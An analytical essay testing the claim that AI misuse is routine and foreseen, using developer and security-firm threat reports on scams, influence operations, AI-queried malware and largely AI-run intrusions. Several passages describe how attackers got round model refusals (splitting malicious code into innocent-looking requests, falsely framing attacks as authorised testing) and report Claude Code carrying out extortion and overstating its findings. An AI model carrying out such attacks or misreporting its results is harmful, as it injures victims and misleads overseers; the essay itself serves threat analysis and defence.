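# Is real-world AI misuse unsophisticated and foreseen? The evidence and what it shows

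## The claim and four explanations for it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm or break the law. Harm that an AI agent causes without a malicious user is a separate problem. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look for misuse among their customers, ban the accounts they find and describe some of the cases in threat reports, which security firms also publish. Threat actors are the people and groups described in these reports, including criminals, state agencies and political groups. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began its series of reports in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts by the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025).

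They concluded that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, but gain no new offensive capability from OpenAI's models. Luke McNamara, an analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, told Computer Weekly for *Google: Don't get distracted by AI, focus on real cyber threats* that people overemphasise AI's role in current attacks and that defenders should focus on the techniques now doing damage. Jiwon Lim, a former intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary. She urged policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases, such as an AI agent that attacks power or water systems through a zero-day (a software flaw that is unknown to the vendor or has no fix when someone exploits it).

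Spelled out more fully than any of these writers spells it out, the sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Recorded misuse is mostly routine: phishing, scams, propaganda, ordinary code.
2. It is of kinds that defenders had already planned for.
3. So attackers put little effort into looking for new ways to cause harm.
4. So harm that nobody planned for is a small part of the risk from attackers, and planning for known misuse covers most of it.

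Steps 1 and 2 describe the record of misuse, step 3 is a possible explanation for it, and step 4 is a forecast. A person can accept the description without accepting the explanation or the forecast, which is roughly the position of OpenAI's investigators. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), they found no new tactics in the cyber cases but still expected "further adversarial adaptations and innovations". Lim also limited her claim to the present.

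### Unsophisticated and foreseen

Writers on the subject often conflate steps 1 and 2, which answer different questions. Step 1 is about sophistication, meaning the skill, originality and coordination an operation shows. Analysts have no agreed measure of it. For an intrusion, they may compare the attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques seen in cyberattacks, or check whether the attackers used a zero-day. For covert influence operations, in which people try to sway opinion while hiding who they are, analysts often use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Because the scale measures reach, a clumsy operation can still score high.

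In step 2, misuse is foreseen if someone described that kind of misuse in a published forecast or a threat model before anyone observed it. A threat model is a defender's written account of who might attack, how, and with what result.

Misuse can be simple and still surprise defenders. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in 2020, its staff prepared above all for disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) also describes spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies, neither of which takes any skill. The staff had not anticipated some of the misuse at all, and had anticipated other misuse but expected less of it. They did not say which examples were which, so "under-weighted" may be fairer than "unforeseen" for these. Because they pictured propagandists writing long misleading articles, they capped the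 length of the model's output, but a pilot study later suggested that such caps had little effect on violations.

The opposite case is misuse that is skilled and foreseen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, labelled GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to alter and rebuild the code until they no longer did. Few criminals could run such a system, yet OpenAI had named malware generation among the risks it was already preparing for in 2022. A critic could fairly object that "malware generation" is broad enough to cover almost any cyber case. Whether misuse counts as foreseen therefore depends on how specifically one describes it.

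Unsophisticated or foreseen misuse can still do serious damage. A routine fraud can ruin its victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month with flirtatious messages, fake dating sites and invented fees. OpenAI based this estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites the episode as severe harm from a product that needed no adaptation. Foreseeing a misuse protects people only if someone acts on the forecast and the defence works. GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African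 government authority, four years after OpenAI had put malware on its list. Nobody knows well how much harm AI-enabled crime does in total, because systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

### Why an attacker differs from a load on a bridge

Adversarial search is the effort attackers make to find ways of causing harm that defenders have not planned for. Step 3 of the argument amounts to the claim that there is little of it. For an engineer designing a bridge, the record of past floods is a fair guide to the next one, because a flood hits the weakest pier only by chance. An attacker may first study the drawings and the safety assessment to find that pier, so past attacks may be a less reliable guide to future ones.

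Security engineers have long distinguished random faults from deliberate attacks. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) contrasted programs that must survive random faults with programs that must survive an intelligent, malicious adversary who keeps trying to make them fail at the worst moment. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) made the same distinction in risk analysis for homeland security, noting that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans.

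*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses a small example to show how search affects a defender's planning. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the death toll of either to 200,000.

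Suppose first that the attacker can learn almost nothing more before acting. He picks B, the better bet. Heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should concentrate on the most likely attack.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and uses A instead, which succeeds three times in ten. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Splitting is now the best plan because of the attacker's research, even though the weapons and the odds known to the defender have not changed.

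Brown and Cox also describe a case in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker, who understands the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he took it into account. The numbers in these examples are invented, and the attackers in them care only about success, whereas someone who misuses a chatbot may want an easy income. But the same reasoning applies to chatbot misuse, and it means that the sceptical argument depends mainly on step 3. Concentrating on known misuse works well if attackers search little, but if they search a good deal, it leaves a gap that a record of past cases will not reveal in advance.

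### How a threat report is made

Most of the evidence for steps 1 and 2 comes from developers, so it matters how they collect it. They start by finding leads. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it uses classifiers (models that sort text by whether it looks harmful), fixed rules, content review, and both manual and automated analysis. Anthropic runs classifiers over users' requests and the answers from its model, Claude, and uses tools that summarise large volumes of conversation so that staff can spot patterns, according to its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). It also gets leads from the staff who enforce its rules, partner organisations and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

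Investigators then read the activity to work out what the user was doing, which a single prompt rarely shows. Most people who translate text, modify code or build websites do so for innocent reasons. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone", so its team judges patterns of behaviour over time. Outside evidence is often decisive. In one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. In another, the behaviour of a group of Korean-language accounts matched a security firm's description of a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea, but OpenAI declined to say who was responsible because it could not independently confirm the link.

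Once the investigators are satisfied, they ban the accounts, pass technical traces to other companies or to governments, and use the case to improve the classifiers. They also write up some cases. OpenAI describes each of these in four parts: the actor, the behaviour, the completions (what the model produced) and the impact. Impact is the weakest part because the company cannot see what happens off its platform.

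Published cases are therefore a selection. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Published cases are also few compared with the number of bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though for breaches of any of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve. A later section discusses how many serious cases never appear in a report.

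### Four explanations for a routine record

Suppose steps 1 and 2 are true. Weak search would account for them, but so would three other things.

Under the **weak search** explanation, attackers may lack the wish or the means to invent new methods, perhaps because the old ones pay well enough. Hughes and colleagues, who study underground forums, argue that people there have little capacity for frontier innovation. They say that academics, security companies and government services discover new classes of software flaw, while criminals show their ingenuity in adapting mature technology and organising the business. Their argument covers the cybercrime underground, but not states or serious organised crime.

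**Limited model capability.** Attackers may attempt more than the models can do. The record from 2024 and 2025 would then reflect the limits of that period's models, which were changing quickly. On one capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into prepared systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Models that work longer without help also make agentic operations possible, in which an AI system carries out a chain of steps with tools while people mainly set targets and review results. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security firm Sophos, calls evidence of wholly new attack types "limited rather than absent" and adds that it may grow as capability increases.

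**Safeguards that block or deter.** A model's refusals affect what misuse its developer later sees in the record. In OpenAI's 2025 report, a Russian-speaking malware developer was refused when he asked for malicious code outright, so he asked for harmless-looking components that he could assemble elsewhere. The investigators therefore saw mainly requests for code that was not malicious in itself, though many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and only some concerned routine tasks. People who expect a refusal may never ask, so they don't appear in the record.

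One possible explanation is **limited detection**, meaning that skilled operators may go unnoticed. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, described an influence operation that moved to Anthropic's model after his team banned it. Anthropic then banned it too, and Nimmo said of where it went next, "we don't have eyes on that". An actor can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can run on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

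Several of these explanations can be true at once, even within one case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports. OpenAI inferred from the reports that the operation had gone ahead without its model, as part of a wider effort that used locally run Chinese models. The safeguard worked on OpenAI's platform, but the operation continued mostly where OpenAI couldn't see it. If the user had not returned for help with the reports, the only record would have been the refused request.

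The explanations do part company over what one should expect to observe.

| Explanation | As models improve, recorded operations should | Skilled cases should come to light through | On models nobody monitors, misuse should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search | get faster and larger, with methods little changed | no one source: developers, victims and third parties should all find few | be as routine as anywhere else |
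| Limited capability | become more skilled soon after each stronger model appears | any of the three, with developers of the strongest models well placed to be first | start out routine and become more skilled as open-weight models catch up |
| Safeguards | stay routine on guarded models, except where someone defeats the safeguards | victims and third parties, while developers see mainly refused or disguised requests | be more skilled and more harmful than on guarded models of equal ability |
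| Limited detection | change with the quality of monitoring more than with the models | victims, security firms and police, with the developer often learning afterwards | include skilled operations, known only from victims, leaks or seized equipment |

The evidence is hard to match to the rows of this table. Developers tend to strengthen safeguards and monitoring as they release better models, so a trend over time combines the effects of three of the rows. A capable model may also do some of the searching for its user, in which case weak search would last only until search becomes easy. The sophistication of an operation also no longer reveals much about the people behind it, and Anthropic's investigators have stopped treating it as a reliable sign. The reason is uplift, the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and without it, in speed, scale, skill or success.

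*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that incident reports rarely specify which model the offender used or how existing defences performed. Even a report that names the models may not show why some were misused and others weren't. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's output). It credits the safeguards on those models, at least for the cyber cases. But the record would look the same if attackers were content with the older models, or if Anthropic failed to notice some attackers.

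## OpenAI's and Google's reports of old methods done faster

Much of what the public knows about how criminals and governments misuse chatbots comes from OpenAI's and Google's series of threat reports. Most cases involve people who already ran scams, hacking campaigns or propaganda and used a language model for part of the writing, translating or coding. The investigators could read the prompts, many of which were for ordinary office work, so these reports are the best evidence the sceptics have.

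OpenAI began reporting misuse in February 2024 with a joint disclosure with Microsoft. State-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its services to create content, write code and research cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of such operations. It described five operations, none of which relied on AI alone, as SC Magazine's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations* noted. A Russian one, "Bad Grammar", used ChatGPT to write political comments for the messaging app Telegram and to debug the program that posted them. Its operators did not always read the output before posting it, and one comment included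 ChatGPT's statement that it could not play a 57-year-old named Ethan Goldstein.

According to LAist, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said at the time that AI helped these groups produce more content and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. They still needed a credible way to put their content in front of people.

The cyber cases followed a similar pattern. In June 2025 OpenAI described Windows malware, which it named ScopeCreep, made by a Russian-speaking developer. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) reports that the developer opened a ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, held one conversation to make one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The developer asked for help debugging a web request, sending alerts about new victims through Telegram,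 and changing the settings of Windows Defender so that the antivirus program would skip the malware. The developer then hid the malware in a copy of Crosshair X, a legitimate tool for video gamers, and put it in a public code repository. It stole passwords and cookies from victims' browsers. The techniques it used to avoid detection, such as encoded text, proxies and loading malicious code through a trusted program, all appear in MITRE ATT&CK. OpenAI found no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

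The most inventive part of the ScopeCreep case may be the disposable accounts. Using each account for only one conversation leaves investigators very little pattern of behaviour to judge.

Some users needed even less from the model. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes people, probably in China, who posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm and had ChatGPT draft flattering emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. One of them, who claimed to be new to programming, asked for simple instructions to install a face-swapping program, and the model answered from the program's public website and documentation. Several governments had already warned that foreign intelligence services recruit officials this way. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had replied to the emails.

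By October 2025, OpenAI's investigators had concluded that malicious users were relying on old methods. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) summarised the trend as adding AI to existing tools instead of building new workflows around it.

### A romance scam, stage by stage

In the Cambodian romance scam mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a criminal business divided the work between a model, its staff and ordinary tools. OpenAI's investigators break scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money.

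OpenAI reports that, for the ping, the scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and to design its logo. They paid to show the advertisements on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. A man who followed the link reached a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. It offered him a menu of women and relationships, and sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.

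On Telegram, human staff using ChatGPT wrote some of the messages to the man, and OpenAI's models generated others automatically. Both steered him to fake dating sites, where a feed showed AI-written announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of tasks he had to pay for, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. Each task cost more than the last, and he paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. For the sting, the scammers invented further fees and took a last payment, which they called the "kill", of the largest sum they thought he could pay. They then blocked him and marked the case as closed.

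The operation also used the model for back-office work. The model translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, helped with the website and the accounts, and produced daily reports that listed each victim with an estimated "kill" value.

ChatGPT therefore did the work of a copywriter, a translator, a clerk and, in part, a receptionist. OpenAI traces scams of this general kind back to nineteenth-century letters and telegrams. Its investigators thought the targeted advertisements, which any business can buy, were a key reason people responded. But they found the mix of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. A romance scam takes hours of conversation with each victim, so automating part of it lets the same staff handle more victims at once. The scammers claimed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a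 day, though these figures are unverified.

A second scam in the same report targeted people who had already been defrauded. The scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre, offered to recover the lost money and charged fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to forge bar association membership cards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes another Cambodian group that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. Such groups evidently look for whatever works, but they choose from existing types of scam.

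### What the Breakout Scale ratings follow

OpenAI often publishes a Breakout Scale rating for an influence operation. Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined the company. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and nobody outside the operation picks up its content. OpenAI describes Category 2 as activity on several platforms with little sign that real people shared it. A Category 3 operation involves several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 the content has reached mainstream media. In Category 5, public figures amplify or respond to the operation. Category 6 is for operations that provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

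Two Chinese campaigns from June 2026 drew little attention. The operators of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They took genuine local reporting about a power grid's capacity auction, which sets the price of guaranteed electricity supply. They then had ChatGPT turn it into comic strips and short comments that blamed AI data centres for rising household bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted these on X with links to real news stories. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins and to do clerical jobs such as extracting usernames and formatting worksheets.

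In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators requested comments and cartoons criticizing American trade policy, and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI put this campaign in Category 1 because most of the posts drew little or no visible response. It did not assign the first campaign a category, but found no meaningful breakout. Fake accounts connected to the second campaign also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI compared this activity with a Chinese network's 2022 attacks on Lynas, a rare-earths company that planned a plant in Texas. Those attacks used much the same method before ChatGPT was released.

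The sceptical reading of these campaigns needs some qualification. They were tame partly because of safeguards, since OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The first team had also studied Facebook's detection systems closely, and it planned backup accounts and repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. OpenAI recorded one tactic that it thought was new, in which the team invented Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages in their names to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer speak out about American policy failures. A person could easily have written those messages, but the team's work was still a modest form of adversarial search, directed at people and platforms instead of at the model.

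In a Russian case from February 2026, an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. AI authorship cannot explain the difference, since all six were AI-written, but the number of followers probably does. This is only one batch of tweets, and without human-written tweets for comparison, it cannot show whether AI text does better or worse than a propagandist's own.

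The ratings that OpenAI has given point the same way.

| Operation and date of report | Main recorded use of ChatGPT | Route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations, May 2024 | Comments, articles, translation, debugging | Mostly their own accounts and websites | None above 2 |
| "Fish Food", Russia, February 2026 | Batches of posts and comments | Accounts with large followings | Top of 3 |
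| "Trolling Stone", several countries, February 2026 | Articles and comments | Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", Russia, February 2026 | Long articles and posts | African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China, June 2026 | Comments and cartoons | Probably fake accounts on X | 1 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran, October 2026 | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | About a dozen online outlets | 4 |
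| "Dark Clark", Russia, October 2026 | Internal reports | Hired researchers, deceived schools, news media | 5 |

### Category 5 with a model that mostly wrote reports

The last two operations in the table come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. OpenAI named the "Dark Clark" operation after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a think tank called the Social Research Center. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* recounts that Russian operators used her name to hire, pay and direct researchers in Latin America. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the researchers produced most of the centre's original content and apparently did not know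 who employed them.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Some of these dealt with pay, hiring and dismissals. OpenAI's investigators inferred from these that the Russians probably controlled the centre rather than merely working for it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC's coverage. The operators also used ChatGPT to help produce forged documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed official of Bolivia's state water company announced that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied this.

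The widest-reaching stunt needed little more than email. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events, a Polish news story followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI gave the operation, "Dark Clark", its first Category 5 rating because it had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex'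 influence operation*.

"Dark Clark" used old methods. OpenAI compared the think tank to a fake news outlet that Russians had run in 2020, and said that both October operations "resemble sophisticated influence operations from the pre-AI era", as quoted in Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. But the methods were not simple, since running a fake employer across a continent takes money, patience and management, and the operation's reach was not small. An operation can therefore use familiar methods and still be skilled, widely seen and damaging, with little help from AI.

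Comparing "Dark Clark" with another Russian front supports the view that people mattered more than text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a front that claimed to be an expert community in Israel. Its operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, much of the academic work on the institute's website appears to be copied and misattributed, and at least three of the Council's experts were listed as affiliates although they had never heard of the institute. By contrast, "Dark Clark" had real researchers doing real interviews, and OpenAI judged it the most complex front it had disrupted.

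The rating applies to the whole operation, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI did. "Dark Clark" might well have been rated 5 without a chatbot. Its operators may also have used other AI tools, perhaps to voice the scripts for their audio recordings. The user behind "No Bell", the Russian campaign in African media, used Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Models that OpenAI cannot observe may have done some of the work that seems to have been done by people and ordinary software.

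The Iranian operation is harder for the sceptics to dismiss. Its operators fed English drafts to ChatGPT, had it edit them to suit particular publications, and then had it write the emails offering them to editors. They used seven invented bylines. Fakti.bg reports that nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, carried at least 21 of them. The total somewhat overstates how often editors were fooled, because one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, where anybody can post without review.

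Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago, KJZZ reported. The same operators used the model to produce social media comments in bulk, which typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits. Unlike the articles, the comments didn't have to satisfy an editor. AI may therefore add most to an influence operation when someone judges the quality of the writing before publication. All three operations rated 4 in the table received that rating because of articles that ChatGPT had written or edited.

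Linvill, by contrast, thought the Russians were using AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught. They made up a good deal in their reports. According to CNA, they asked the model to find incidents they could claim credit for even if they had played no part. The Iranians' internal reports used a misleading calculation that may have been meant to inflate their social media results. These people were trying to impress whoever paid them, which is a different aim from finding new ways to cause harm. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation from 2025 whose users even had ChatGPT write its performance review.

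### What Google means by a breakthrough

Google's Threat Intelligence Group monitors misuse of Gemini and investigates intrusions for clients, so it can see some attacks from the victim's side. In January 2025 it reported that Gemini was making threat actors more productive but that they had not yet developed novel capabilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that year.

In November 2025, Google reported that adversaries had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. The example that drew the most attention was PROMPTFLUX, a small VBScript program designed to install other malware. It uses a built-in key to access Gemini and request new code that antivirus software will not recognise. The aim was to change the malware faster than security firms could learn to recognise it, and one version requested a rewrite of the entire program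 every hour.

PROMPTFLUX is a poor example of live use, however. Its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program with the new code, and Google found that in its current state it could not compromise a victim's device or network. A better example from the same report is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian military hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine. It posed as an image generator while using Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to generate Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents. Any competent programmer could have written those commands into the program, but generating them with a model keeps them out of the file that antivirus software inspects. That method is new, but virus writers have disguised their code since the 1990s by making it change its own appearance.

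Google then reported in February 2026 that it had seen no state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queries a model while it runs, was already known by then, so Google evidently did not count such malware as a breakthrough. The term "breakthrough" also excludes time savings, better-written phishing messages and larger numbers of targets, however much harm these do in total. The finding covers only the state-backed groups and influence operations Google had observed, so it does not show what ordinary criminals or unobserved groups had achieved.

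In October 2025, OpenAI's investigators reported on whether its own models had given threat actors a new offensive capability, while Google's investigators asked whether anybody's use of AI had transformed the threat. Both findings could be true even if there had been a new and serious attack, provided the attacker used another company's model and the attack didn't transform the wider threat. Neither company measured how hard attackers had searched. The findings support the first step of the sceptical argument, that recorded misuse is mostly routine, much better than the third, that attackers search little.

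Google published a report on 16 November 2026, after earlier ones in May and September that are relevant to more autonomous intrusions. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, summarised it in Odia. The basic methods had not changed, and criminals were still using stolen passwords and attacking systems without the latest updates. But Google's analysts found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework, which was connected to several advanced models, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. The server also held notes in Russian and data stolen from victims, mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. In at least one case, the attackers had gone from a new update to a working attack within hours, with no person involved.

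A sceptic can fairly call this an old method done faster, since attackers have long studied updates to find the flaws they repair. The speed still matters, because many defences depend on the attacker being slow. An organisation that takes a week to install an update may be safe from a person who needs two weeks to write the attack, but it is exposed for days to a system that can write it in an afternoon.

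## Reports of intrusions run largely by AI

In most of the cases described so far, people ran the operation and a model helped with parts of it. Since August 2025, Anthropic and Google have published cases in which a model did much of the hacking itself, including finding weak points, breaking in, copying the data and sometimes choosing the next step. These are the hardest cases for the sceptical argument. How far they count against it depends on whether any technique was new, whether the attackers combined old techniques in a new way, what the model changed, and whether anyone other than the publisher has checked the account.

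### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Claude Code is a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

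The operator began by giving Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which it consulted throughout. In the file, the operator falsely described the work as authorised security testing and set out preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. Inside a network, it collected passwords and located the important servers. When a first attempt to hide a tool from antivirus software failed, it supplied other ways to disguise it. It also sorted the stolen files, read each victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

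Ransomware gangs had long threatened to publish stolen data, and the intrusion methods were also familiar. This case was unusual because one AI system broke in, did the accounting and wrote the extortion letters, so a single person could do work that a gang would normally divide among its members. Anthropic says that Claude made both strategic and tactical decisions, such as which data to take. That may slightly overstate Claude's role, since the operator had supplied the methods and the targeting rules.

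Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic shared technical traces with partners but did not name the victims, and the instruction file and ransom notes printed in the report are simulations. Anthropic disclosed the sums demanded but not whether anyone paid.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had noticed in September and labelled GTG-1002. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Only a small number of the attempts succeeded. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a security company running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical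 work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Security researchers raised doubts within days. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that let other defenders look for the same attacker on their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else does. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because an ordinary scanning program also performs nearly all the actions in a scan. The model could have performed most of the actions without supplying most of the skill.

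Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had already conceded some of the critics' points in its original report, where it wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and that the attackers had relied mostly on open-source testing tools.

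Anthropic did not withdraw the main finding. In September 2026 it wrote that the same way of operating had since spread to every class of actor it investigated, although it now called the November campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity. By then it was also publishing web domains and network addresses for some of its cases, which partly answers the complaint about evidence. The public case for GTG-1002 still depends mainly on Anthropic's own account.

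### A zero-day with a chatbot's handwriting

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and this flaw was in a real product, where a third party could check it. Google's analysts found the exploit while examining tools that several established criminals had prepared for a mass attack. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch.

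Google had no record of the attackers talking to a model, so it inferred the use of AI from the script, which had long tutorial-style comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. Google does not believe the attackers used Gemini, and it did not name another model.

A chatbot's style shows at most that a chatbot wrote the script, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked for the code. Google's second piece of evidence is the flaw itself. The software's developer had added an exception that contradicted the security rule, and conventional scanning tools tend to miss this kind of mistake because nothing crashes. Language models are better at noticing it because they can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. A careful human reviewer might also notice it. Google expressed high confidence that a model supported both the discovery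 and the writing of the exploit, but its evidence for the writing is stronger.

The exploit may never have harmed anyone. It worked only for an attacker who already had a valid password, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

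Getting around a login check is an old kind of attack, and defenders plan for zero-days in general, but they had no defence against this one until Google found it. The same report says that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploit code. Other actors experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases so that it would examine software more like an experienced analyst. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this volume of work would be impractical without AI.

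### Credential theft in under six hours

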